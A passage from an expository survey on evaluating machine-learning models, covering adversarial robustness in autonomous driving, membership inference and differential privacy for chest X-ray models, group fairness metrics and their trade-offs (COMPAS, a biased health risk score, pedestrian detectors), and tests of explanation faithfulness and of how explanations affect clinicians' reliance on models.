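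Simulations of complete driving systems also give mixed results. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three attacks on four object detectors, along with the tracking, planning and control software that uses their output. According to the summary in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), even attacks that made more than 70% of detections fail could leave the car's behavior unchanged. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, found that a misleading pattern on one pedestrian's clothes failed in all ten runs, but when two pedestrians wore it and moved in coordination, the car stopped in up to half the runs. In *AD²* (2026), interfering with only some of the camera's frames made a simulated car drive significantly worse. The rest of the driving system therefore often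 corrects a detector's mistakes, but not reliably.

### Is this a safety measure or a laboratory one?

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives several reasons for measuring robustness. One reason is that real attackers may exploit a model that lacks it. Another is that it shows progress that accuracy doesn't, since small changes to its inputs can reduce a model with superhuman accuracy to guessing. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper mainly about language models, call robustness to small changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade. They regard it as necessary for security but not sufficient.

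Robust accuracy is clearly not sufficient, because attackers don't have to keep their changes small. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag. Robust accuracy is necessary for a model that has to withstand attack by itself, but the tests on commercial cars suggest that a vehicle can resist an attack that fools an image classifier. It is most relevant where a person can submit an exact digital file and profit from an error, for example by sending a doctored photograph with an insurance claim. Tests in rain and darkness, and tests of the whole car, are better evidence that a pedestrian detector is safe.

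### Who was in the training data?

A model trained on hospital records may reveal information about the patients, even if the hospital encrypts the records and restricts access to them. In a membership inference attack, someone who can query the model tries to determine whether a particular person's record is in the training data. If the hospital trained the model only on records of people with HIV, finding that a person's record is in the data reveals their diagnosis.

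Strobel and Shokri (2022), in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe membership inference as a game in which the attacker has to guess whether a model was trained on a dataset that includes a person's record or on the same dataset without it. Models are usually more accurate and more confident on cases from their training data, so a simple attack is to guess that the record was included whenever the model's error on it is below a threshold. The attacker can choose the threshold by training similar models on other data.

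Strobel and Shokri score attacks by average accuracy, where random guessing scores 50%, but an average can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose an attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members identifies 20 members with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. Its accuracy is 50.5%, which looks harmless even though the attack has exposed those 20 people's membership. Another attack might score higher, at 55%, without identifying anyone with certainty.

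A better test sets a very low false positive rate, such as one per 1,000 non-members, and measures the share of members that the attack still identifies. At that rate, random guessing would identify 0.1% of members, and the first attack identifies at least 2%. A low false positive rate matters even more when few of the people checked are members, for the same reason that most positive results are wrong when a disease is rare.

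### Differential privacy

A failed attack doesn't show that a model is private, just as a failed search for adversarial examples doesn't show that it is robust. Differential privacy provides a proof instead. It limits how much one record can change the probability of any result of training. For every set S of possible results, and for any two datasets that differ by one record:

P(result in S with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S without it) + δ

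The same must hold with the two datasets swapped. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance. At ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7. Leaving δ aside, a result that would occur 10% of the time without your record can occur at most 27% of the time with it. The same limit applies to attacks, so a membership inference attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 0.27% of members.

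Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, note that there is no standard way to choose the privacy budget, ε. They suggest setting a limit on an attacker's odds of learning something sensitive, then calculating ε from that limit. An attacker who starts with even odds that your record is in the data can reach at most 2.7 to 1 at ε = 1, a probability of 73%. At ε = 8, the limit is about 2,981 to 1, or 99.97%. A model trained with ε = 8 may still leak very little in practice, but differential privacy no longer guarantees much protection.

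Some evaluators estimate ε by attacking the model. Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues warn in *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) that a published ε may be a rough score, an estimate that ignores sampling error, or a proper confidence bound. The number means little unless it is published with its assumptions.

### The cost for chest X-rays

To train a network with differential privacy, developers usually limit how much each example can influence an update to the model and then add random noise to the update. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, measured what this costs on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. They started from networks with different earlier training, called pretraining, and averaged the AUROC over five findings and all five datasets:

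| Pretraining | AUROC without privacy | AUROC at ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Other chest X-rays, with labels | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| The same X-rays, with differential privacy | 0.844 | 0.772 |
| Web photographs, without labels | 0.857 | 0.732 |
| ImageNet photographs, with labels | 0.846 | 0.668 |
| None | 0.639 | 0.521 |

The drop in AUROC from private training ranged from 5 points for the best starting point to almost 18 for ImageNet. A network that already recognizes features of X-rays has less to learn from the protected data, so the noise does less harm. In a second study, *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026), a network pretrained on ImageNet had an AUROC of 0.888 without differential privacy and 0.745 at ε = 1.

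Relaxing the limit from ε ≤ 1 to ε ≤ 9 raised the best model's average AUROC by less than one point, to 0.830, while the factor in the guarantee rose from 2.7 to about 8,100. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues cite a review of 74 studies that found medical imaging models still clinically useful near ε = 10. Their own results suggest that a hospital that chooses its pretraining well can get a much stronger guarantee with almost the same performance.

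The best result, in the first row, has a guarantee that covers the X-rays from the final stage of training but not the 153,255 used in pretraining. Extending the guarantee to those X-rays lowers the AUROC at ε ≤ 1 from 0.821 to 0.772. The method also limits the influence of each X-ray rather than each patient, so for a patient with three X-rays in the data, the factor at ε = 1 is e³, or about 20, instead of 2.7.

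## Does the model treat groups of people fairly?

A model can perform well on average but much worse for one group of people than for another. Laws limit unequal treatment of protected groups, which are people who share a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity. Evaluators check for unequal treatment by computing the same rates for each group and comparing them. They disagree about which rates should be equal, and in most cases no model can make all of them equal.

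### Which rates should match?

The simplest comparison is between selection rates, the share of each group that gets the outcome people want. If a lender approves 45% of applicants from one group and 60% from another, the difference is 15 percentage points and the ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American hiring, the ratio should be at least 0.8 (Kusner and Loftus, 2020, in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*). If the highest selection rate for any group is 25%, every other group's rate should be at least 20%.

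*An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Singh, Varshney and colleagues, 2021) computed this ratio for models that predict whether a mortgage application will succeed. In the training data, lenders had approved 85.7% of Black applicants and 94.1% of White ones, a ratio of 0.91. Two types of model trained on these same decisions had ratios of 0.95 and 0.25. But a good ratio doesn't make a model useful, since a model that approved everyone would have a perfect ratio of 1 and an accuracy of 93.6% on these data.

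Selection rates also ignore whether the applicants would have repaid. Other measures compare decisions with outcomes. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines the main ones, which use the four counts of the confusion matrix:

| Requirement | What must match across groups | Calculation for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Share of people flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone |
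| Equal error rates | False positive rate and false negative rate | FP / (FP + TN) and FN / (FN + TP) |
| Equal predictive value | Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) |
| Calibration within groups | Event rate among people with the same estimate | events / people, at each estimate |

The false positive rate (FPR) is one minus specificity, and the false negative rate (FNR) is one minus sensitivity. If a lender refuses everyone its model flags as a likely defaulter, the FPR is the share of reliable borrowers it refuses. Equality of opportunity, a looser requirement, is met as long as reliable borrowers in every group have the same chance of a loan.

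The last two rows of the table are similar but not equivalent, because a calibrated model can still have different predictive values for different groups. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with an estimated risk of 50% or more, and the estimates are right for both groups. In one group, half of the refused applicants have a risk of 60% and half have a risk of 90%, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 75%. In the other group, every refused applicant has a risk of 60%, so the PPV is 60%.

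### Similar people and imagined people

A lender could equalize two groups' approval rates by approving some applicants at random, which would be unfair to the individuals it passed over. Individual fairness instead requires that similar people get similar predictions, but deciding who is similar is difficult. Kusner and Loftus give the example of job advertisements for people who differ only in sexual orientation. If employers have discriminated against gay people in hiring and pay, two equally able people may have different work histories, and the data will make them look less similar than they are.

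Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to another group. To test this, the evaluator needs a causal model, which specifies what influences what, because changing a person's group can also change other entries in their record. In Kusner and Loftus's example, a person's country of origin influences their religion, and both influence whether they get a work visa. The visa also depends on their type of work, which neither country nor religion affects. An algorithm that used only type of work would therefore be counterfactually fair with respect to religion.

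If religion did affect the work people could get, the same algorithm might not be fair. Several causal models usually fit the same data, so whether it is judged fair depends on assumptions that researchers can't check with that data alone. They can test some of these assumptions by experiment, for example by showing doctors two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group. But a name is a small part of what ethnicity involves, so such experiments can underestimate discrimination.

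### Why the rates conflict

Suppose a lender assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. Half of group A would default, compared with a fifth of group B, and the model has the same PPV and the same FNR for both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would default, refused | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Would repay, refused | 100 | 40 |
| Positive predictive value | 400 / 500 = 80% | 160 / 200 = 80% |
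| False negative rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 200 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |

A refusal is equally likely to be justified in both groups, but a reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B.

Chouldechova shows that some such gap is unavoidable. If the prevalence is p, true positives make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group and false positives make up (1 − p) × FPR. The PPV determines the number of false positives for each true positive, which is (1 − PPV)/PPV. It follows that:

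FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and for group B it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different prevalences, their FPRs have to differ. If the model instead had an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 20% in both groups, its PPV would be 94% in group A and 80% in group B. All three measures can match across the groups only if the prevalences are equal or if the PPV is 100% and neither group has any false positives.

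*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for probabilities, before anyone chooses a threshold. It considers calibration within groups and two kinds of balance. People who would default should have the same average estimate, x, in both groups, and people who would repay should have the same average estimate, y, in both groups. Calibrated estimates average out to the prevalence, so 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 in group A and 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2 in group B. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means perfect prediction. The three conditions are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the prevalences are equal. The paper also proves that a model can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is close to perfect or the prevalences are close to equal.

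Both papers respond to a dispute about COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made the score, replied that a high rating was equally predictive for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. If the PPV and FNR were the same for both groups, this difference alone would make the FPR 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

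The way a model is used can determine which requirement to give up, a choice the proofs leave open. Chouldechova shows that if flagged people get a harsher penalty, people who did nothing to deserve it are penalized more on average in the group with the higher FPR. The difference between the groups' averages is the extra penalty times the gap in FPRs. If the lender charged flagged applicants four percentage points more interest instead of refusing them, reliable borrowers would pay an average of 0.8 points extra in group A and 0.2 in group B. If a flag brings help, such as extra medical care, a gap in FNRs matters more because the people harmed are those who need help but aren't flagged.

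### The health score that predicted cost

All of these measures except selection rates rely on recorded outcomes, and the records can be biased. For example, arrest records depend partly on how closely the police watch a group. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documents a serious case in American healthcare. Health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programs that offer extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year.

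The researchers studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital, using data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Outside researchers can rarely examine commercial models in detail, but this team had the model's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health and costs.

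At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and other measurements were consistent with the diagnoses. Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

The model did not use race as an input. The problem was its label, the outcome it learned to predict. The developer wanted to find patients with great medical needs but trained the model to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. The model therefore underestimated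 the needs of patients who received less care.

Checking the model's predictions against its own label, cost, would have missed this. The model was roughly calibrated as a predictor of cost for both groups. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, and in the top 5% of scores it cost $35,541 and $34,059. More accurate cost predictions would not have removed the bias, because costs understated Black patients' needs.

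To measure the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on different outcomes and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
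| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models were similarly good at finding patients with high costs and poor health, but the share of Black patients almost doubled from the first model to the last. The researchers also simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illness data that no model could have had in advance, so the 26.7% in the table is a better guide to the share a new label can produce.

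Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients of its own. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. In a joint experiment with the researchers, a new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a later study of the same case, agrees that predicting need more directly can make such a model more accurate and more equitable, and also examines the choice of inputs.

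The new label has weaknesses too. A chronic condition counts only if a doctor has diagnosed it, and people with less access to care may have more undiagnosed illness. The researchers also followed the health systems in assuming that the sickest patients benefit most from the program. Neither costs nor diagnoses can confirm this, because it depends on the effect of treatment.

### Pedestrians

For a car's camera, the natural measure to compare across groups is the miss rate, the share of pedestrians the system fails to detect. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandao, 2019) found that detectors of the time were clearly worse at detecting children. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported a larger test of eight detectors on 8,311 street images from Europe and the United States. The images had no labels for sex or age, so two people added them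 by hand.

In the revised version of the study, the detectors missed an average of 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. Every detector missed a higher share of children than adults on all four image collections, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and collection. The reason is probably size, since both children and missed pedestrians tend to take up less of the image, but that doesn't make the children any safer. The gap would barely affect an overall score, because only 591 of the more than 20,000 people with age labels were children. Leaving them out would lower the overall miss rate by only about 0.6 percentage points.

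The detectors missed about 17% of both men and women during the day. At night, they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

The findings on skin tone changed between versions. In the first version, the detectors' average miss rate was 7.5 percentage points higher for dark-skinned pedestrians than for light-skinned ones, and the researchers' university publicized the result under the headline *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*. Almost all of that gap came from two of the eight detectors, with gaps of 31 and 28 points, while the other six averaged about 0.2 points. In the revised version, the same two detectors missed light-skinned pedestrians slightly more often, by day and by night, and the average gap across all eight was 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The evidence that the detectors are worse at detecting children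 is therefore much stronger than the evidence about skin tone, although both appear equally in the headline.

These figures are miss rates for research models on single images. A car has many chances to detect a pedestrian as it approaches, and it may have other sensors, so a miss rate of 44% does not mean it would fail to stop for 44% of children. But the test was too easy in one respect, because Li and colleagues labeled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) extends the fairness analysis to pedestrians' poses and to partly hidden people.

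### Unknown, small and overlapping groups

An evaluator can't measure bias between groups without knowing who belongs to each one, and often nobody has recorded this. US lending law generally stops lenders from asking about race except for mortgages, while EU law lets developers use sensitive data under strict conditions to detect bias. Leaving group membership out of a model doesn't prevent bias, as the health score showed, because other inputs can stand in for it. A home address, for example, can predict race well.

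Some evaluators guess people's groups from names, addresses or photographs, but wrong guesses tend to make gaps look smaller. Suppose a model misses 10% of cases in one group and 30% in another of the same size, and the evaluator assigns a random fifth of each group to the other. The measured rates will be 14% and 26%, so a gap of 20 points will look like one of 12. Lenders also can't calculate the false positive rate directly, since they don't know which of the people they refused would have repaid.

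Small groups give imprecise results. If a model finds 90% of 50 ill people, the 95% margin of error is about ±8 points. If it finds 80% of 50 ill people in a second group, the difference of 10 points has a margin of about ±14, so the model could be equally good for both. To reduce the margin for the first group to ±2 points, an evaluator would need about 860 ill people. If 1% of the group is ill, that means testing about 86,000 of its members. Even a large study can have this problem. Li and colleagues' percentages imply that their night images included only 71 children, so one detector's miss rate for those children has a margin of about ±11 points.

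A result of "no significant difference" may therefore mean only that the sample was too small. Conversely, an evaluator who makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level can expect about one significant difference by chance, even if the model treats every group equally.

Groups also overlap, and separate checks by sex and by race can miss a problem that affects only a combination of the two. Suppose a lender receives equal numbers of applications from four groups:

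| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 60% approved | 30% approved | 45% |
| White applicants | 30% approved | 60% approved | 45% |
| Average | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The lender's approval rates are equal for men and women and equal for Black and White applicants (a ratio of 1 in both cases), but it approves Black women half as often as White women or Black men. Checking every combination of groups leaves fewer people in each sample, since two sexes, three age bands and five ethnic groups already give 30 combinations. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not study overlapping racial and ethnic identities because of how they classified patients.

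### Equality by making results worse

A developer can also close a gap without helping anyone. Suppose a model finds 90 of 100 cancers in one group and 80 of 100 in another. If the developer makes it miss ten more cancers in the first group, the rates become equal, but nobody in the second group is better off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this levelling down. It argues that levelling down is common because developers define fairness as the absence of a gap and then look for the most accurate model that meets the definition. A model can meet that definition by doing worse for one group as well as by doing better for the other.

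Mittelstadt and colleagues object that levelling down does needless harm wherever performance is valuable in itself, as in medicine. They add that it shows little concern for the disadvantaged group, since its members still have a poor model, and that it may stigmatize them as the cause of other people's worse results. It also fails by the standards of most theories of justice. Someone who gives priority to the worst off, or who wants everybody to have enough, has no reason to prefer two groups scoring 80 and 80 to the same groups scoring 90 and 80.

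The objection to levelling down applies only when one group's loss doesn't help the other. If a care program has 100 places, giving more of them to sicker Black patients leaves fewer for White patients, but the places go to people with greater needs. Someone could also defend levelling down as a temporary measure, arguing that a powerful group will push harder for a better model if it has to share the bad one. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider philosophical and legal defenses and conclude that they rarely succeed in practice, because developers don't collect the evidence needed to support them. That seems right for a cancer test, where levelling down would certainly cause the ten missed cancers but might bring no political benefit.

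A better reply is that the gap is still useful for diagnosis, and the problem is using it as a target. A gap in health between groups with equal scores led the researchers and the health score's manufacturer to try a new label.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group, such as 85% sensitivity. The developer of the cancer model would then have to find at least five more cancers in the second group, by collecting better data or by lowering its decision threshold and accepting more false alarms. A model with sensitivities of 99% and 85% would still meet this minimum, so evaluators should also publish the rate for each group. The advantage of a minimum over equal rates is that a carmaker could equalize its detector's miss rates by missing more adults, but could reach a minimum detection rate for children only by detecting more children.

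## Can an explanation of a model's output be tested?

Unequal error rates can show that a model fails one group, but not which inputs led it to do so. Some models are designed so that a person can read them directly, such as a credit scorecard that adds 20 points for a steady job and subtracts 40 for a missed payment, or a decision tree with a few branches. Nobody can read a neural network with millions of internal numbers this way, so developers use a separate method to explain its outputs afterwards. Evaluators can test whether such an explanation reflects what the model computed, a property called faithfulness, and whether it helps people make better decisions. Many current explanations do badly on tests of faithfulness, and the evidence on whether they improve decisions is mixed.

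### Attributions, maps and counterfactuals

Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose a lender's model estimates a 60% risk of default for an applicant with a low income and a missed payment. The lender compares this applicant with a reference applicant, who has an average income, no missed payments and a risk of 10%. The model gives these estimates for the four combinations:

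| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | 10% | 30% |
| Low income | 20% | 60% |

The calculation changes the reference applicant into the real one, one input at a time. If income changes first, it adds 10 points and the missed payment then adds 40. If the missed payment comes first, it adds 20 points and income then adds 30. Each input's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in the two orders, which is 20 points for income and 30 for the missed payment. Together they make up the whole difference of 50 points.

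The answer depends on the reference. Compared with someone who also missed a payment but has an average income, the applicant's risk is 30 points higher, and all 30 are due to income. The number of combinations doubles with each extra input and passes a million at 20, so programs such as KernelSHAP estimate Shapley values from a sample. LIME, another popular program, makes many altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the black box's outputs. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed using Shapley values to select the reasons that American lenders must give refused applicants.

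For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels the output is most sensitive to. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a map shows which region influenced the output, but not which feature in that region. A bright patch over a lung could mean that either fluid or a chest drain influenced the output.

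A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk of 25% or more, the applicant would have got the loan without the missed payment (20% risk) but not with an average income (30% risk). The lender can confirm this by running the model on the changed inputs. But the applicant can't undo a missed payment, so a correct counterfactual may still be useless as advice.

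### Deleting and restoring inputs

To test faithfulness, evaluators often delete the inputs that an explanation names and measure how far the model's estimate falls. They can also do the reverse, keeping only the named inputs or restoring them one by one, and measure how much of the estimate returns. These tests can disagree. Suppose a model gives a patient a 90% probability of diabetes, based on two blood tests that measure much the same thing and on the patient's weight:

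| Explanation | Estimate without the named input | Estimate with only the named input |
|---|---|---|
| "The first blood test" | 90% | 80% |
| "The patient's weight" | 80% | 20% |

Deleting the named input favors the explanation that names weight, because the second blood test makes up for the loss of the first. Keeping only the named input favors the explanation that names the blood test, which is almost enough by itself. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three published measures of faithfulness can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. They argue that neither order has to be a mistake, because an explanation can claim either that the output depends on an input or that the input is enough to produce it. An auditor therefore has to decide which claim matters before choosing a measure. A review cited in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation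 of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) found more than 400 measures of explanation quality.

A more basic problem with deletion is that removing part of a photograph means putting something in its place, such as a gray square, and the model may never have seen a photograph like that. Its estimate might fall because the picture is strange, even if the missing part was unimportant. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explanation methods depends heavily on what replaces the deleted parts. One remedy, proposed for language models in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), is to include inputs with gaps in the training data.

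An earlier remedy, a 2019 benchmark called ROAR, retrains the model after each deletion. On this benchmark, many popular methods identified the important inputs no better than chance, according to the summary in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026). But retraining produces a different model. In the diabetes example, the new model would learn to rely on the second blood test, so the first would look unimportant even if the original model had used it.

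Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoided unnatural inputs by working with computer-generated silhouettes of birds, from which they could cleanly remove a wing or a beak. The true importance of a part was the change in the model's output when that part was missing. They then compared six explanation methods with these true values:

| Method | Area under the curve (0.5 is chance) | Similarity to the true importance (1 is perfect) |
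|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| RISE | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Gradient | 0.50 | 0.38 |

LIME came first on one measure and last on the other. LIME and KernelSHAP first divided each image into regions, which helped them separate the bird from the background, but they did not reliably identify the parts of the bird that mattered. The "true" importance is also measured by deleting one part at a time, so the first blood test in the diabetes example would score as worthless. Even so, four of the six methods did little better than chance at finding the relevant areas in very simple pictures. Results on tables of data, such as loan applications, depend on the setting. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found no attribution method that was best throughout its benchmark, and recommends choosing a method by its measured fidelity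 instead of its reputation.

### Scrambling the model

A randomization check replaces the model's trained weights with random ones and produces the explanation again. Random weights contain nothing the model learned, so a faithful explanation should change. Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier work in which many saliency methods gave maps that did not depend on the underlying model.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether an explanation can expose a shortcut. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark was a useful clue. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it was no use. The third had no watermarks. The network trained on the first version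 relied on the watermark, since its AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark no longer indicated the animal.

Five attribution methods failed to show this difference clearly. When a test picture had a watermark, they gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, regardless of which pictures the network had been trained on. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained at most 3%. A simple edge-detecting filter with no access to the network produced similar maps.

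These results don't prove that every map was unfaithful. A network that has never seen a watermark may still react to one, and the third network's AUROC fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.87, when half the test pictures had one. A network trained on useless watermarks may also have learned to discount them, which involves using those pixels. But a developer who sees a bright watermark on a map wants to know whether the network has learned a shortcut, and could not tell from these maps. The shortcut showed up when the test pictures were changed and AUROC was measured.

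### Tests that a useless explanation can pass

Evaluators also check several simpler properties. Each is reasonable, but an explanation can have it without being faithful:

| Property | What evaluators look for | A useless explanation that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The attributions add up to the difference in output | All 50 points assigned to income |
| Sensitivity to the weights | A different explanation after scrambling | Random noise, drawn afresh each time |
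| Stability | Nearly the same explanation after a tiny change to the input | The same map for every image |
| Sparsity | Only a few inputs named | One input chosen at random |
| Agreement | The same result from different methods | A map of edges, if the other methods also highlight edges |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some methods satisfy completeness by construction, so they pass that test trivially. Stability is hard to interpret because the model itself may be unstable. If a tiny change to an image changes the model's output from "benign" to "malignant", a faithful explanation should change too. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* argues that a stability score describes a model and an explanation method together, so a score from one network may not hold for another.

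Different explanation methods often disagree, as LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did on four real datasets in a study summarized in the same paper. If two contradictory explanations measure the same property of the model, at least one must be wrong, but they may measure different properties. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) adds that models of different types can make the same predictions and still have different attributions. Those attributions can both be correct, since one diabetes model could use one blood test and another model a different test.

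Agreement with experts is a poor test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. If a model relies on chest drains to detect disease, a faithful saliency map should highlight the drain, while a radiologist would mark the disease. In a 2022 benchmark, seven saliency methods located disease on chest X-rays significantly worse than radiologists did. This is a good reason not to use the maps to locate disease, but it doesn't show that they misrepresent what the model relied on.

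### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

An explanation can be faithful and still mislead its reader, so researchers also test explanations on people. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, proposed a measure they call the trust coefficient:

trust coefficient = information shared by people's answers and the model's predictions / information shared by people's answers and the true labels

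Both quantities are in bits per second. A coefficient above 1 means that people's answers follow the model more closely than they follow the truth. Schmidt and Biessmann paid online workers to judge whether 1,024 film reviews were positive or negative. Some workers saw plain text, while others saw three highlighted words that LIME or a simpler method, COVAR, had picked as important to a model's prediction:

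| | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' accuracy | 78.0% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| Seconds per review | 8.9 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Trust coefficient | 0.71 | 0.96 | 1.22 |

The workers never saw the model's predictions or knew that there was a model, so the coefficient measures influence rather than trust. Schmidt and Biessmann intended the coefficient to reflect the time people take, but both rates use the same average time, which cancels out. A perfect model would always score 1, because its predictions would be the true labels. COVAR's highlights made the workers more accurate as well as more dependent on the model, which a single ratio can't show.

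A more useful measure is how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured both for 46 physicians who answered medical questions before and after seeing a language model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians had first answered wrongly, they adopted a correct answer from the model 34% of the time if it had no supporting citation and 77% if it had one. When they had first answered correctly, they resisted a wrong answer from the model 92% of the time without a citation but only 35% with one. Citations seem to have made the physicians more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, though answers with citations may have differed in other ways too. A citation is also not an account of what the model computed.

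If a model is usually right, people who follow it more often will be more accurate on average, so testing explanations only with a good model can make them look more helpful than they are. Jabbour and colleagues' 2023 study avoided this by including bad models. It randomly assigned 226 American clinicians to see a model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without, as The Hospitalist reports. The clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. An unbiased model improved their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them, according to Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians Struggle to Spot Biases in AI Diagnostic Model Despite Explanatory Data*. A deliberately biased model made them less accurate, and explanations did not prevent this.

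Newer studies also mostly suggest that explanations add little to the benefit of a model's predictions. Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 with the model's predictions and 14.3 when explanations were added. The improvement from adding explanations was not significant, and some clinicians did worse with them, though a study of ten people could easily miss a modest benefit. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when saliency maps were added. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, a study of skin diagnosis in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 found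 that clinicians performed best, and resisted wrong advice better, when they saw only the prediction.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which explanations did help clinicians overall, counting both the correct advice they accepted and the wrong advice they rejected. Too little trust can also be a bigger problem than too much. Nicolson and colleagues' model had an average error of 9.4 days by itself, but clinicians who saw its explanations ignored estimates better than their own more than twice as often as they followed worse ones.

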